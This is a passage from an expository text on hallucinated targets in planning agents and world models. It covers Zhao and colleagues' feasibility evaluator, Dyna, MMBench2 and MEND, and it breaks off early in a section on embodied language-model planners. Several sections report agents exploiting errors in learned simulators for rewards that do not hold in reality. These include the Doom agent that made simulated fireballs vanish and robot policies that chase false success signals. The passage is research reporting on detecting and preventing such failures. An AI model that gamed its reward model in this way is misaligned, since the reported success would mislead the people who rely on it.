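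In this work, a target is a state or set of states that an agent's model generates for planning. For an agent that plans as it acts, the target is a subgoal to reach on the way to the final goal. For Dyna, the target is a predicted next state, whose value the agent learns from. The component that produces targets is called the generator.

### A sword, a shield and a monster

The main test environment, SwordShieldMonster, is a grid in which the agent moves one cell at a time. Entering a lava cell ends the episode. The only reward comes from defeating a monster, which requires both a sword and a shield, and reaching the monster without them also ends the episode. The agent picks up an item by entering its cell and cannot drop it. The lava is placed at random, but at least one safe route always exists.

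A state includes what the agent is carrying as well as where it is. Because the agent keeps every item, some moves between states work in only one direction:

| The agent has | It can still reach states in which it has |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing, the sword, the shield, or both |
| The sword | The sword or both |
| The shield | The shield or both |
| Both | Both |

A permanently impossible target is one that the agent cannot reach from any state. For example, the generator might produce a grid with no agent in it, or one with the agent in a cell surrounded by lava. The second grid breaks no obvious rule, but no route leads to that cell.

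A temporarily unreachable target is a real state that the agent cannot reach from its current state. Once the agent has the sword, it cannot reach any state without the sword, even one it was in a few steps earlier. Such targets are easy to overlook because nothing in the generated picture is wrong. The same picture would be a good subgoal for an agent that had not yet found the sword.

Both kinds of impossible subgoal can make a plan look better than it is. A route through an enclosed cell may be shorter than any real route, and an agent that tries to follow it may step into the lava. In one of the paper's examples, the agent already has both items, but its plan begins with a state in which it has neither.

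### Feasibility and delusion

The paper defines feasibility by how long the agent takes to arrive. Let D be the number of steps until an agent in state s first reaches target g while following its policy. D is infinite if the agent never arrives. The feasibility of the target within a time limit τ is

P(D ≤ τ) = P(D = 1) + P(D = 2) + … + P(D = τ)

A target is feasible within the limit if this probability is above zero. For both kinds of impossible target, the probability is zero no matter how long the limit is.

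The limit depends on how the agent uses its targets. Dyna needs a limit of one step because its model predicts what happens immediately after an action. A real cell ten moves away is therefore infeasible as a next state, although it may be a good subgoal. Feasibility also depends on the policy, since an agent that has not learned to avoid lava may have little chance of reaching a cell that a better agent would reach easily.

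If a target consists of several states, the agent only has to reach one of them. Removing the impossible states doesn't change the probability of reaching the target, so a target is infeasible only if all its states are.

The paper uses "hallucination" to mean generating an infeasible target. It borrows the term "delusion" from psychiatry to mean a false estimate that the agent cannot reject. Delusional planning behaviour occurs when the agent adopts an infeasible target because of such an estimate, so a generator can hallucinate without causing this behaviour if the agent rejects the target. Zhao argues that generators which generalise to new situations will always produce some infeasible targets, and therefore concentrates on rejecting them.

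### Why practice on reached targets is not enough

Some agents cannot reject a target. Director, for example, follows whatever subgoal its generator supplies. Other agents estimate how far away a target is, but they usually learn to do so only from targets they have reached.

The standard method is hindsight relabelling. Suppose the agent sets out for the monster but only gets as far as the shield. Training can treat the shield's cell as if it had been the target all along, which turns a failed attempt into a useful example. Two common versions differ in where they take the replacement target from:

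- "Future" takes it from a later point in the same episode.
- "Episode" takes it from any point in the same episode, earlier or later.

The "future" strategy uses only training targets that the agent went on to reach, so every one is reachable. Because the training data includes no case in which the right answer is "never", the estimator's output for an impossible target is a guess, and more training of the same kind does not help.

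"Episode" supplies some unreachable targets, such as a state from before the agent picked up the sword. But it can never pair a state in which the agent has only the sword with one in which it has only the shield, since no single episode contains both, and it includes no enclosed cells. Both methods provide few examples of distant targets because lava ends many episodes early.

### Learning how long a target takes to reach

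Zhao and colleagues add a small network, the evaluator, which learns from the agent's experience and from the generator's targets. Adding it requires almost no change to the agent or the generator. After a step from state s to state s′, it makes the update

D(s, g) ← 1 + D(s′, g)

On the right-hand side, D(s′, g) is 0 if s′ satisfies the target, and infinite if the episode ends in s′ without reaching the target. The rule works like the temporal difference updates described earlier, except that it counts steps instead of rewards.

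Suppose the agent has the sword, the target is a state without it, and every estimate starts at 3. No state the agent can enter matches the target, so a full round of updates raises the estimates to 4, the next round raises them to 5, and so on up to the largest value the network can output. For a reachable target, the estimates stop rising because a step into the target always counts as 1. A program only needs to check whether each new state matches the target, so nobody has to label the impossible targets.

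The evaluator learns a probability for each possible arrival time instead of a single average. The experiments used 16 bins, the last of which covers all longer times, including never arriving. A hypothetical version with five bins and a discount factor γ of 0.9 shows how it works.

| Target and starting point | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 or more, or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
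| Open cell, from the next state | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Open cell, from the current state | 0 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Enclosed cell, from the current state | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.95 |

The second row is the first row moved one place to the right, because the agent needs one more step from its current state. Adding up the bins gives the feasibility. Within three steps, it is 0.10 + 0.40 = 0.50 for the open cell and 0.02 for the enclosed one. Within four steps, it is 0.80 for the open cell and 0.05 for the enclosed one.

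The same probabilities also give the expected discount, which planners use to compare routes. It is the sum of γᵗ over the arrival times t, weighted by their probabilities. If the last bin counts as 0, the expected discount is 0.10 × 0.81 + 0.40 × 0.729 + 0.30 × 0.656 ≈ 0.57 for the open cell and about 0.03 for the enclosed cell. Suppose the rest of the route is worth 0.8 from the open cell and 1 from the enclosed cell, which looks like a shortcut. The plans are then worth about 0.46 and 0.03, so the agent goes through the open cell without needing a separate rule to reject the enclosed one.

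One drawback is that the last bin does not distinguish distant states from unreachable ones. With 16 bins, a real state 20 steps away falls in the same bin as an impossible one, and two cells on the 12 by 12 grid can be more than 20 steps apart. This matters less for an agent that reaches distant places through a series of nearby subgoals.

### Supplying the missing examples

The update can push an estimate towards infinity only if the training data includes impossible targets. Two further kinds of relabelling add these targets.

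The "generate" method replaces the target in a training example with one that the generator has just produced. If the agent can never reach that target, the evaluator's estimate rises. This exposes the evaluator to the generator mistakes it will have to judge during planning, but running the generator takes extra computation.

"Pertask" takes the replacement from any stored episode of the same task. An agent that has only the sword can now be paired with a state from another episode in which it had only the shield. The agent's current and target items can be paired in 16 ways, and the target is unreachable in 7 of them, so such examples should be common. But all these targets are real states, so "pertask" supplies no permanently impossible ones.

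The default mixture takes half of its targets from the same episode, a quarter from other episodes and a quarter from the generator. The same-episode targets matter because the evaluator must also judge nearby, reachable targets correctly. In an earlier version of the work, *Identifying and Addressing Delusions for Target-Directed Decision-Making*, Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2024) trained Skipper's own estimator on each source alone. With only generated targets, the estimator learned to recognise permanently impossible states but misjudged reachable ones, and the agent did badly on new tasks. With only targets from other episodes, it estimated short distances poorly, and the agent did worse on new tasks than all the other versions compared.

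### The eight experiments

The 2025 study used SwordShieldMonster and a simpler grid, RandDistShift, in which the agent always starts with both items. Since it has nothing left to pick up, RandDistShift has no temporarily unreachable targets, and any impossible target there is permanently impossible. Each of four set-ups ran in both environments:

| What used the evaluator | What it had to judge |
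|---|---|
| Skipper | Subgoals in a network of possible routes |
| LEAP | Subgoals in a single planned sequence |
| Dyna | Predicted next states |
| No planning agent | Sets of up to five neighbouring cells |

The last two experiments tested the evaluator by itself, on data from an agent moving at random. A target now counted as reached if the agent came within one cell of it. The evaluator's errors fell for every kind of target. This suggests that it can handle sets of states, but the experiments did not test whether this improves an agent's decisions.

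Zhao and colleagues trained Skipper on SwordShieldMonster with 20 random seeds. Each run used 50 grids of 12 by 12 cells and lasted 1.5 million interactions. During training, the agent could start in any nonterminal state, including one in which it already had an item.

They then tested the agent on 80 new grids, 20 at each of four lava settings: 0.25, 0.35, 0.45 and 0.55. Training used a setting of 0.4, so half of the new grids had less lava than the training grids and half had more. Every test was also harder because the agent started with neither item and at the edge furthest from the monster.

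The study used three main measures:

- **Feasibility error** is the average difference between the estimated and true number of steps to a target. The true number for an impossible target counts as 16, the maximum output, so an estimate of 4 steps would be wrong by 12.
- **Frequency of delusional plans** is how often the agent adopts an impossible target. For Skipper, this means choosing one as the next subgoal. For LEAP, it means including at least one in the planned sequence.
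- **Performance on new tasks** combines the results from all 80 new grids.

The researchers could calculate the first two exactly because the grids are small enough for a program to work out which states are reachable from which.

### Skipper

Skipper generates candidate subgoals and links them into a network. It estimates the reward and the discount for travelling between each pair, calculates the best route to the final goal, and heads for the first subgoal on that route. It already estimated whether it could reach a subgoal, which it learned to do from targets in the same episode.

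On SwordShieldMonster, about 3% of the generator's candidates were permanently impossible and about 5% were temporarily unreachable. Skipper keeps 24 candidates on this grid, so a typical set would contain about two it cannot currently reach. Even a low rate can do damage, because the planner looks for the best route and may choose an impossible shortcut if the agent underestimates its distance.

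Training the generator on later states from the same episode produced fewer temporarily unreachable targets than training it on all states from the episode or on states from other episodes. None of these choices eliminated permanently impossible targets. The evaluator and the generator need different training data because examples that teach the evaluator to reject impossible targets can teach the generator to produce them.

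Adding the evaluator significantly reduced feasibility errors and delusional plans for both kinds of impossible target, and improved performance on new tasks. Zhao reports these effects as learning curves with 95% confidence intervals. The generator learned the same way with and without the evaluator, so the drop in delusional plans is good evidence that the evaluator was rejecting impossible subgoals.

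Raising the share of generated targets reduced the number of plans with permanently impossible subgoals, and raising the share of targets from other episodes reduced the number with temporarily unreachable ones. An equal mixture of targets from the same episode and from other episodes, with no generated targets, performed best on new grids. This fits an environment in which temporarily unreachable states are the main problem. On RandDistShift, which has no temporarily unreachable states, the mixture with the most generated targets did best, although Skipper already performed well there without help.

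Rejecting impossible targets may not have caused all of the improvement in performance. Targets from other episodes also made Skipper's estimates for distant, reachable states more accurate, which would help it plan even if its generator never hallucinated.

### LEAP

LEAP plans a complete sequence of subgoals. It starts with random sequences, keeps those with the shortest estimated total distance to the goal, generates new ones similar to them, and repeats. It then heads for the first subgoal of the best sequence.

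LEAP is more vulnerable to impossible subgoals than Skipper because a single one invalidates LEAP's whole sequence, while Skipper can switch to another candidate. If 8% of generated subgoals were impossible and LEAP chose three at random, about 22% of sequences would contain at least one (1 − 0.92³). LEAP's search for short distances can raise this share because it favours subgoals whose distances are underestimated.

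On the 12 by 12 version of SwordShieldMonster, LEAP failed so often that the results were hard to analyse. The researchers used an 8 by 8 grid instead and limited each plan to three subgoals. The evaluator again reduced the number of impossible subgoals in the plans, and training with any of the three mixtures led to better performance on new tasks than training on the same episode alone. Performance improved considerably more on RandDistShift.

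On SwordShieldMonster, LEAP planned the fewest temporarily unreachable subgoals when trained on mixtures that included targets from other episodes, but it performed best with a mixture of only same-episode and generated targets. Zhao suggests that the generated targets, many of which are reachable, also taught LEAP to estimate real distances more accurately. If so, avoiding impossible subgoals explains only part of the benefit of relabelling.

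### Dyna

In their Dyna experiments, Zhao and colleagues tested a learned remedy for the problem behind the Hallucinated Value Hypothesis of Jafferjee and colleagues. For each batch of real steps, the agent also learned from an equally large batch of simulated ones. The evaluator estimated the probability that the agent could reach each predicted state in one step, and the agent skipped the update if this probability was below 5%.

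In the corridor example, the evaluator should learn to assign W, the cell inside the wall, a one-step feasibility close to zero. The agent would then skip the false update.

With rejection, Dyna's value estimates were closer to the correct values in both environments, and it performed significantly better on the 50 training grids. The researchers did not test it on new grids because they do not expect this kind of agent to generalise well.

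These experiments compared Dyna with and without rejection. Rejection also reduces the amount of simulated training, which can help by itself, as Barkley and Fridovich-Keil's results showed. A third agent that discarded the same number of simulated steps at random would have separated the two effects. The more accurate values are consistent with the evaluator removing harmful updates, but they do not show how much of the improvement came from choosing the right updates to remove.

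### Beyond small grids

The grids made the study possible, because in most environments no program can list every reachable state. They also limit what the study establishes, because the evaluator only had to compare simple layouts and could test exactly whether the agent had arrived.

Zhao and colleagues tried a harder case, DreamerV2, an agent that imagines future states as internal representations while learning to play Atari games. Two such representations are almost never identical, so the researchers had to decide how similar they must be to count as the same state. They compared the representations and the rewards and values the agent predicted from them. The agent then left out the values of imagined states that the evaluator judged unreachable.

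After 100,000 interactions, the improvement was negligible. The researchers suggest that the representations were still changing too much for the evaluator to learn from them. They think longer training might help, but lacked the computing power to try it. They also outline how to attach the evaluator to five other agents, including MuZero, but did not test it on them.

Larger systems seem to have the problem. Zhao recalls a conference talk in which David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, said the team had struggled with delusions in shogi, a Japanese game related to chess. This is an anecdote, and it doesn't show whether this evaluator would have helped.

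Checking a target requires only one pass through a small network, but handling a rejection can take longer. Dyna can skip an update, while an agent that needs a subgoal must generate another or explore at random. The agent may not have time to do so if the environment changes quickly.

The evaluator can also reject feasible targets. An agent that wrongly rejects a safe subgoal may choose a riskier one instead. Dyna's 5% threshold could cause a related problem in environments where actions have random outcomes, since a real outcome that occurs 3% of the time would fall below it. The agent would then learn nothing from simulations of these rare outcomes, some of which may be dangerous.

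Finally, the method needs a way to tell whether the agent has reached its target. Some planning agents never check for arrival because they use the target as a signal to maximise. Others plan only a list of actions, without a target state. In both cases, the evaluator has no arrival time to learn. Zhao leaves open how hallucinations affect agents that never check for arrival.

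## World models that generate false futures

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, trained an agent to survive in the video game Doom by having it practise entirely in a learned simulation of the game. Monsters across a room shoot fireballs, and the score is the number of time steps the agent stays alive, up to 2,100. Unlike a Dyna agent, this agent took no steps in the real game during training that could correct its false values.

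The simulator had two parts, which learned from 10,000 games played at random. One compressed each frame into 64 numbers. The other used those numbers, the agent's action and a memory of earlier frames to predict a probability distribution for the next frame's 64 numbers. It also predicted whether the agent would die. Sampling from the predicted distribution step after step produced a playable game.

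In early experiments, the agent learned to move in ways that kept the simulated monsters from firing in some games. When a fireball began to form, the agent could move so that it vanished. Neither trick works in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that the agent had found situations unlike those in the training games, and that the simulator's predictions were wrong in these situations. The agent also received the simulator's internal memory as an input, which made errors easier to find and exploit.

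To fix this, they made the simulation less predictable by raising the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into each sampled prediction. They trained an agent at each of five temperatures and then tested each agent in 100 real games.

| Temperature | Average score in the simulation | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
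| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the trained agents survived almost the whole simulated game but did no better in the real game than an agent that moved at random, which scored 210. At a temperature of 1.15, the agent did better in the real game than in the simulation, because the added randomness had made the simulation harder. Choosing a temperature by simulated scores alone would have led to the worst setting, so finding a good one required tests in the real game.

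At a sampling temperature of 0.10, the agent needed no trick to avoid fireballs because the simulated monsters never fired, whatever it did. The sampled predictions always gave the likelier outcome, which was no new fireball.

### Exploitation since 2018

The same problem has appeared in robotics, where developers now train control policies inside models that generate video. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports that several policies partly collapsed into actions that made little sense in reality but earned high rewards in the model, and that these policies had a lower success rate on the real robot. *WoVR* (2026) describes the mechanism as a false success signal, in which the generated video shows the task completed and RL reinforces the actions that led there. *HaWMPO* (2026) tries to limit this problem by penalising badly hallucinated segments during training.

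*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives the problem a formal definition. Let J(π) be the total discounted reward that policy π earns in the real environment, and Ĵ(π) the total that the world model predicts. The model is exploitable if there are two policies for which

J(π) > J(π′) and Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π)

If the actual reward is 0.8 for a careful route and 0.3 for a risky one, but the world model predicts 0.8 and 0.9, an agent that relies on the model's predictions takes the risky route.

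The paper proves that if the available policies include all small variations on at least one policy, any model that distinguishes between policies at all must either match their true ranking exactly or reverse at least one pair. Such a model cannot err only by rating unequal policies as equal, which would be harmless. But the reversal may be tiny and may never arise in training. The paper therefore also considers a looser standard that ignores reversals below a chosen size, and derives a planning horizon within which no larger reversal can occur.

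### MMBench2 and three kinds of false future

The proof shows that errors matter, but it does not show where they arise. In a June 2026 study, researchers looked for errors across 210 simulated control tasks, including robot manipulation, walking, mazes and arcade games. The study's dataset, MMBench2, contains 427 hours of video, about 23 million frames, with the action and reward recorded at each step. The researchers trained a world model with 350 million parameters on 200 of the tasks and held back the other ten.

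The model has a tokenizer and a dynamics model. The tokenizer's encoder compresses each frame into a short code, and its decoder turns a code back into a picture. The dynamics model takes the codes of past frames and the chosen action, and predicts the next code. The researchers distinguish three failures:

- In a perceptual failure, the tokenizer misrepresents the scene. It may redraw a maze with walls in the wrong places, so that even a perfect prediction of movement would take place in the wrong maze.
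- In an action-marginalised failure, the model predicts a plausible future that hardly depends on the action. The agent steers left, and the predicted scene continues much as it would have if the agent had steered right.
- In a scene-diverging failure, the predicted sequence departs from what really happens. A ball that has left the screen, for example, may teleport back into play.

Two tests label the second and third failures. For the action-shuffle test, the model predicts one step ahead from real frames, first with the true actions and then with actions taken from other examples in the same batch:

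action-shuffle ratio = prediction error with shuffled actions / prediction error with true actions

If the error is 0.010 with the true action and 0.015 without it, the ratio is 1.5, and the true action clearly helped. The researchers count the action as ignored when the ratio is below 1.1. A low ratio doesn't always mean the model is at fault, since a ball in mid-air follows the same path whatever the paddle does.

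The other test compares the model with a very simple forecast that repeats the last real frame for the whole sequence. Both forecasts receive a PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio), which measures how closely a picture matches the true one:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(M² / MSE)

ΔPSNR = PSNR of the model's prediction − PSNR of the repeated frame

M is the largest possible pixel value and MSE is the mean squared error. Halving the MSE raises the PSNR by about 3 decibels (dB). A sequence counts as divergent if ΔPSNR is zero or less, which means the model did no better than a frozen picture.

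### Predicting where the model will fail

Both tests need the true future, which an agent does not have when it plans. The researchers therefore propose three warning signs that come from the world model itself.

The **tokenizer residual** is the difference between a scene and the tokenizer's reconstruction of it. It is large when the tokenizer cannot represent the scene.

**Flow instability.** The dynamics model starts each new frame as random noise and refines it in eight steps. At each step it estimates the finished frame x̂ and moves the current version z towards it:

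z ← z + d · (x̂ − z) / (1 − σ)

Here d is 1/8, and σ rises from 0 for pure noise towards 1 for a finished frame. The first step covers an eighth of the distance to the estimated frame x̂, and the last covers all that remains. The process is unstable if x̂ shifts between steps.

**Inter-seed variance** measures how much a model's predictions of the same future disagree when each starts from different random noise. It is the average squared distance of the predictions from their mean. In an environment with real randomness, some disagreement would be correct.

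All three signs had a rank correlation with ΔPSNR of about 0.80 in magnitude, with stronger warnings corresponding to worse predicted sequences. The table gives the AUROC of these signs and some simpler measures for identifying the two labelled failures on the 200 training tasks.

| Measure | Action ignored | Scene divergent |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer residual | 0.887 | 0.919 |
| Flow instability | 0.868 | 0.939 |
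| Inter-seed variance | 0.873 | 0.934 |
| Amount of motion in the scene | 0.803 | 0.927 |
| Distance to the nearest training examples | 0.814 | 0.731 |
| Number of training frames for the task | 0.596 | 0.534 |

The three signs are good at detecting failure in general but do not identify its type. For example, the best predictor of an ignored action was the tokenizer residual, which concerns how the model represents a picture.

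For divergent scenes, they also added little beyond the amount of motion, which scored 0.927 on its own. The label may partly explain this, because a frozen picture is hard to beat when little is moving. As with word position in captions, comparing a detector with a simple baseline shows how much of its success needs a more elaborate explanation.

### Rebalanced training and new data

The researchers attribute these failures to gaps in coverage, meaning combinations of situation and action that are rare or missing in the training data. They first tested this with the existing data by sampling every task equally often instead of sampling frames at random, which favours tasks with long episodes. For the same number of episodes, a task with 1,000 steps per episode would supply 40 times as many examples as one with 25.

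After 30,000 more training steps each for the tokenizer and the dynamics model, this rebalancing raised ΔPSNR by an average of 0.88 dB over the base model, which corresponds to about 18% less squared error. The action-shuffle ratio rose by 0.29.

Extra training could account for some of these gains, but another version is a partial control. Its tokenizer had the same rebalanced training, while its dynamics model received the additional steps with the old sampling. Its picture quality improved by only 0.42 dB, and its action-shuffle ratio rose by just 0.02. Rebalancing the dynamics training therefore seems to have produced about half the gain in picture quality and nearly all the gain in sensitivity to actions.

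Rebalancing cannot supply situations that the data lacks. The researchers used several methods to collect 50 new episodes for each of the ten held-out tasks. They then trained the model further on each set, together with new data from ten familiar tasks. In the curiosity-driven method, a planner looked for sequences with a high tokenizer residual so that the agent went where the model was likely to be wrong.

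They also measured how useful the model was for control. A planner simulated candidate sequences of 32 actions, refined the best ones, carried out 16 actions, and then planned again. Scores run from 0 to 1.

| New data for the ten unseen tasks | ΔPSNR (dB) | Action-shuffle ratio | Control score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −12.52 | 1.29 | 0.276 |
| Agent that takes no action | +0.66 | 1.55 | 0.163 |
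| Random actions | +2.66 | 2.00 | 0.228 |
| Curiosity-driven | +3.00 | 2.00 | 0.325 |
| Expert policy | +2.84 | 2.04 | 0.362 |
| Human play | +3.89 | 2.42 | 0.362 |
| All of these combined | +4.02 | 2.34 | 0.390 |

Acting at random, without a world model, scored 0.118. Curiosity-driven collection reached about 90% of the score obtained with expert or human data, without needing either. It achieved 57% of the possible improvement over the 0.276 that the model scored with no new data. Each score averages only three episodes on each of ten tasks, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

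### Whether hallucination is a coverage problem

The researchers conclude that hallucination in world models is inherently a matter of data coverage. Their interventions support only the weaker claim that better coverage reduces it. Every new source of data raised ΔPSNR on the unseen tasks by at least 13 dB.

Data from an agent that did nothing made the predicted pictures far more accurate but lowered the control score from 0.276 to 0.163. Data from random actions also lowered the score. Idle and random agents seldom succeed, so the model may have learned little about the outcomes a planner looks for. On the ten familiar tasks, combining all the sources gave a control score of 0.308, lower than human play alone (0.384) and slightly lower than the idle agent's data (0.316). More varied data therefore does not reliably make a model better for planning.

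Whether training data has good coverage also depends on the test. In tests on human play, the model trained on human play had a ΔPSNR of 5.58 dB, compared with 3.04 dB for the model trained on expert data. On expert episodes, the model trained on expert data had the higher ΔPSNR, at 2.64 dB compared with 2.20 dB.

As a predictor of failure, distance from the training examples scored 0.731 for divergent scenes, well below the score for the amount of motion. This suggests that missing data is not the whole explanation, because distance should then be among the best predictors. However, distance is an imperfect measure of coverage, since two frames can look alike and still require different predictions.

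The tokenizer results are more favourable to the hypothesis, though they complicate it. PSNR here measures how well a tokenizer reproduces a real frame.

| Tokenizer | Familiar tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| MMBench2 model, before new data | 38.29 dB | 17.34 dB |
| MMBench2 model, after new data | 39.66 dB | 38.04 dB |
| Wan 2.1, ready-made | 36.45 dB | 36.62 dB |
| Stable Diffusion's, ready-made | 33.32 dB | 32.39 dB |

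The ready-made tokenizers, trained on far larger collections of general images or video, reproduced the unseen tasks about as well as the familiar ones. Broad training data can therefore prevent a perceptual failure even without examples of the particular task. The comparison covers only the reproduction of real frames, and the researchers did not build a world model around a ready-made tokenizer to see whether its predicted futures improved.

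The tokenizer was also the main obstacle on unseen tasks. Training only the dynamics model on the new random-action data left ΔPSNR at −11.29 dB. Training the tokenizer as well raised it to +2.66 dB.

The Doom experiment is a counterexample to the strong claim. All five agents practised in the same kind of simulator, trained on the same 10,000 games. Those games contained plenty of fireballs, but none appeared in the simulator at the lowest temperature. The way the simulator sampled its predictions produced this false future, and raising the temperature removed it without new data.

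*Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of safety research by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), lists incomplete data, partial observability, bias in the model and unsuitable training objectives as possible causes of false predictions. In the survey's example, a robot loses track of an obstacle that has passed out of view and predicts a clear path. More recordings of such scenes might not help if the model's memory does not keep the obstacle's position.

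Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, separate coverage from model error mathematically. Their measure of a bad decision is regret, the difference between the result of the best action and that of the chosen one. It has an upper limit:

regret ≤ ε · ‖α* − α‖ + predicted loss

ε is the model's error in judging actions, measured on the training distribution. α is the probability that the planner takes an action divided by the action's frequency in the training data, and α* is the same ratio for the best possible planner. If a planner always takes an action that makes up half of the recorded examples, the ratio for that action is 2. If the action makes up 2% of them, the ratio is 50. The last term is how much the planner gives up, by the model's own estimate, when it does not follow the best action.

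Because the first term is a product, poor coverage does little harm if the model is accurate, but large model errors still do harm when coverage is good. Kim and colleagues turned the formula into a test of whether to trust a decision. In a simulated task of pushing objects on a table, the decisions that passed had an average regret of 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the rest. The visual quality of the generated video did not separate good decisions from bad ones.

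### What kind of data teaches a model to heed actions

The action-marginalised failure can be explained more by the kind of data than by the amount. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *World Models Dream of Success* that if a dataset shows only one action in each situation, a model can fit it perfectly without using the action. Recordings of experts come close to this, because experts tend to do the same thing in the same situation.

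Xu and colleagues tested a released robot model that predicts how well a sequence of actions will turn out. It gave 79% of 484 failing sequences a score above 0.5, and its average scores for successful and failing sequences were almost identical. To repair the model, they altered the actions in successful demonstrations from some point on, for example by releasing an object too early, and ran the altered sequences to see whether they failed.

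One experiment compared training on two sets of 140 failures, one made by altering demonstrations and the other taken from the robot policy's own failed attempts. The number of failures per task, the successful examples and the length of training were the same. After training on the altered demonstrations, the model scored successful sequences an average of 0.124 higher than failing ones, compared with 0.014 higher after training on the policy's own failures.

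The comparison somewhat favours the altered demonstrations because the test failures were made in the same way. It still shows that equal numbers of failures can have very different effects. The result fits the coverage hypothesis if coverage means seeing several actions tried from the same starting point, but not if it means having more footage.

On a physical robot arm, the predicted video looked more like success for 27 of 30 failing sequences before the repair and for 10 after it. The repair did not improve the robot policy itself. In simulation, the policy's average success rate was 96.6% after the repair and 96.8% after ordinary training of the same length.

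A model can also respond too weakly to actions whose effects are easy to see. *Counterfactual Action Evaluation, Observation Bottlenecks, and Representation Geometry* (2026) ran a simulator forward from the same state with different actions and kept the cases with the largest visible differences. The model's predictions differed much less between actions than the true outcomes did. Some apparent failures of this kind may be errors in the test. *Was the Model Given the Right Action?* (2026) warns that a model can follow actions well and still score badly if the evaluator encodes them differently from the training data.

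### MEND: could the environment have produced this?

MMBench2's tests define failure by the size of a prediction error. *MEND* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues, 2026) instead defines a predicted next state as hallucinated if it lies outside R(z, a), the set of states that the true environment could reach from state z after action a. A longer rollout is free of hallucination only if the environment could have reached every state in it under the actions taken so far. This definition resembles the one-step feasibility test used to reject impossible subgoals and Dyna targets, but here the system has to judge a detailed scene.

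The definition covers two cases. An unreachable state is one that no action could produce from z, as when an agent passes through a wall. An incorrect action outcome is a state that only a different action from the one the agent took could have produced from z.

Alrasheed and colleagues studied a released world model, DINO-WM, in two simple navigation environments, Wall and PointMaze. The model represents each scene as 196 tokens, one for each patch of the image, and predicts the tokens of the next scene. The researchers left the model unchanged and trained a separate network to check its output.

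This second network learned only from real transitions. During training, the researchers added random noise to the true next state, and the network learned to point back towards the clean version, given the current state. Its output s, called the score, is a direction for every token. It has three uses:

1. To detect a hallucination, MEND squares and adds up all the components of s. A large total means that the prediction is far from anything that normally follows the current state.
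2. To locate the error, it measures the length of s for each token separately.
3. To correct the prediction, it moves the tokens in the direction σ²s, where σ is the noise level.

In a one-dimensional example, suppose the only valid next position is 3 and the model predicts 5. With σ set to 1, the ideal score is −2, so the full correction moves the prediction to 3. MEND applies 30% of this correction at a time, so the first step moves the prediction to 4.4.

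| Environment | Detection, AUROC | Simple density model, AUROC | Change in error after one correction | Predictions improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 0.801 | 0.648 | −6.4% | 98.5% |
| PointMaze | 0.691 | 0.631 | −3.0% | 99.5% |

The comparison detector is a weak baseline because it fits a single bell curve to valid states. MEND was worse at detecting errors in PointMaze than in Wall but better at locating them, with an AUPRC of 0.874 against 0.712 (chance is 0.50). The moving agent occupies only a small part of the maze, so an error changes the scene as a whole very little but stands out in a few tokens.

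These figures measure reachability only indirectly, because the researchers could not list every reachable state and instead labelled a prediction wrong if its error was above the median. Half of all predictions therefore count as hallucinated, however good the model is. The researchers defend this method on the grounds that both environments are deterministic, so each action has only one correct outcome and a large error means that the prediction does not match it. Detection also stayed stable when they changed the threshold. In an environment with several valid outcomes, the same method would mark correct alternatives as wrong.

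MEND also detects only some of the errors its definition covers. Its network does not receive the action, so it can recognise unreachable states but not a reachable state that belongs to a different action. Alrasheed and colleagues built a second detector for that case, which reconstructs the action from the predicted change and compares it with the real one. It scored 0.490 on Wall, no better than guessing. They explain that the world model had received the action, so even its wrong predictions were usually consistent with that action. A model that ignored actions, like those in the MMBench2 study, could therefore produce false futures that MEND fails to detect.

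MEND's corrections are reliable but small. During a rollout on Wall, it had to correct every step because the effect of a single early correction soon disappeared. The reduction in error shrank from 8.2% at the first step to 3.5% at the ninth, while the uncorrected error grew by 60%. MEND cannot correct some of the error. If the model places the agent in the wrong part of an open room, the image may still be a valid next state, and it contains no information about which way to move the agent.

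Alrasheed and colleagues did not test whether the corrected predictions help an agent choose better actions. The MMBench2 control scores are a reason for caution, because the model trained on an idle agent's data predicted images far more accurately than before but was worse for planning.

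## Embodied agents sent after objects that are not there

The agents that Zhao and colleagues studied produced their own impossible subgoals. A user can also give a household robot an impossible goal, such as putting the knives in a dishwasher that the kitchen does not have. Developers now use language models and VLMs to turn users' requests into plans, and researchers test these models in simulated homes and buildings. Most of the models tested are ready-made, with no RL training on the task, and many read a text description of the scene instead of seeing it.

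### Four ways to make the task and the scene disagree

In *HEAL*, Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) tested 12 language models in two simulators, VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR. Each model received an instruction and a text list of the objects in the scene, with the states each object could take. It then wrote a set of goals, such as the clothes being inside the washing machine, for other software to turn into movements. The researchers used the models as released, without RL or any other training on the tasks.

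Starting from an existing benchmark, they created 2,574 prompts in which the instruction and the list disagree. They used four alterations:

- Distractor injection adds an absent object to the instruction without changing the task. The user wants clothes washed but also mentions a refrigerator.
- Object removal deletes something the task needs, such as the washing machine, from the list.
- Synonym substitution renames objects on the list, so that a bucket becomes a pail. The task is still possible.
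- Scene-task contradiction replaces the whole list with objects from an unrelated scene. The instruction is to put soap into the washing machine, but the list contains only a table and a plate.

The researchers count an error when the goals name an object that is not on the list, and no robot moves in these tests. Their CHAIR rate is the share of named objects that are absent, as it is for captions. Their POPE rate is the share of deliberately missing objects that the goals mention.

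Both rates give harmless and dangerous goals the same weight. One model, told to shelve some books without bumping into a printer that was not there, added the goal of not touching the printer. A robot would meet that goal by doing nothing. Writing "bucket" for an object listed as "pail" also counts as an error, although it matters only if the robot's software cannot match the two words.

The table gives CHAIR rates in VirtualHome, in per cent, for half of the models.

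| Model | Unaltered | Distractor | Object removed | Synonyms | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 19.7 | 48.6 | 37.6 | 40.2 | 57.1 |
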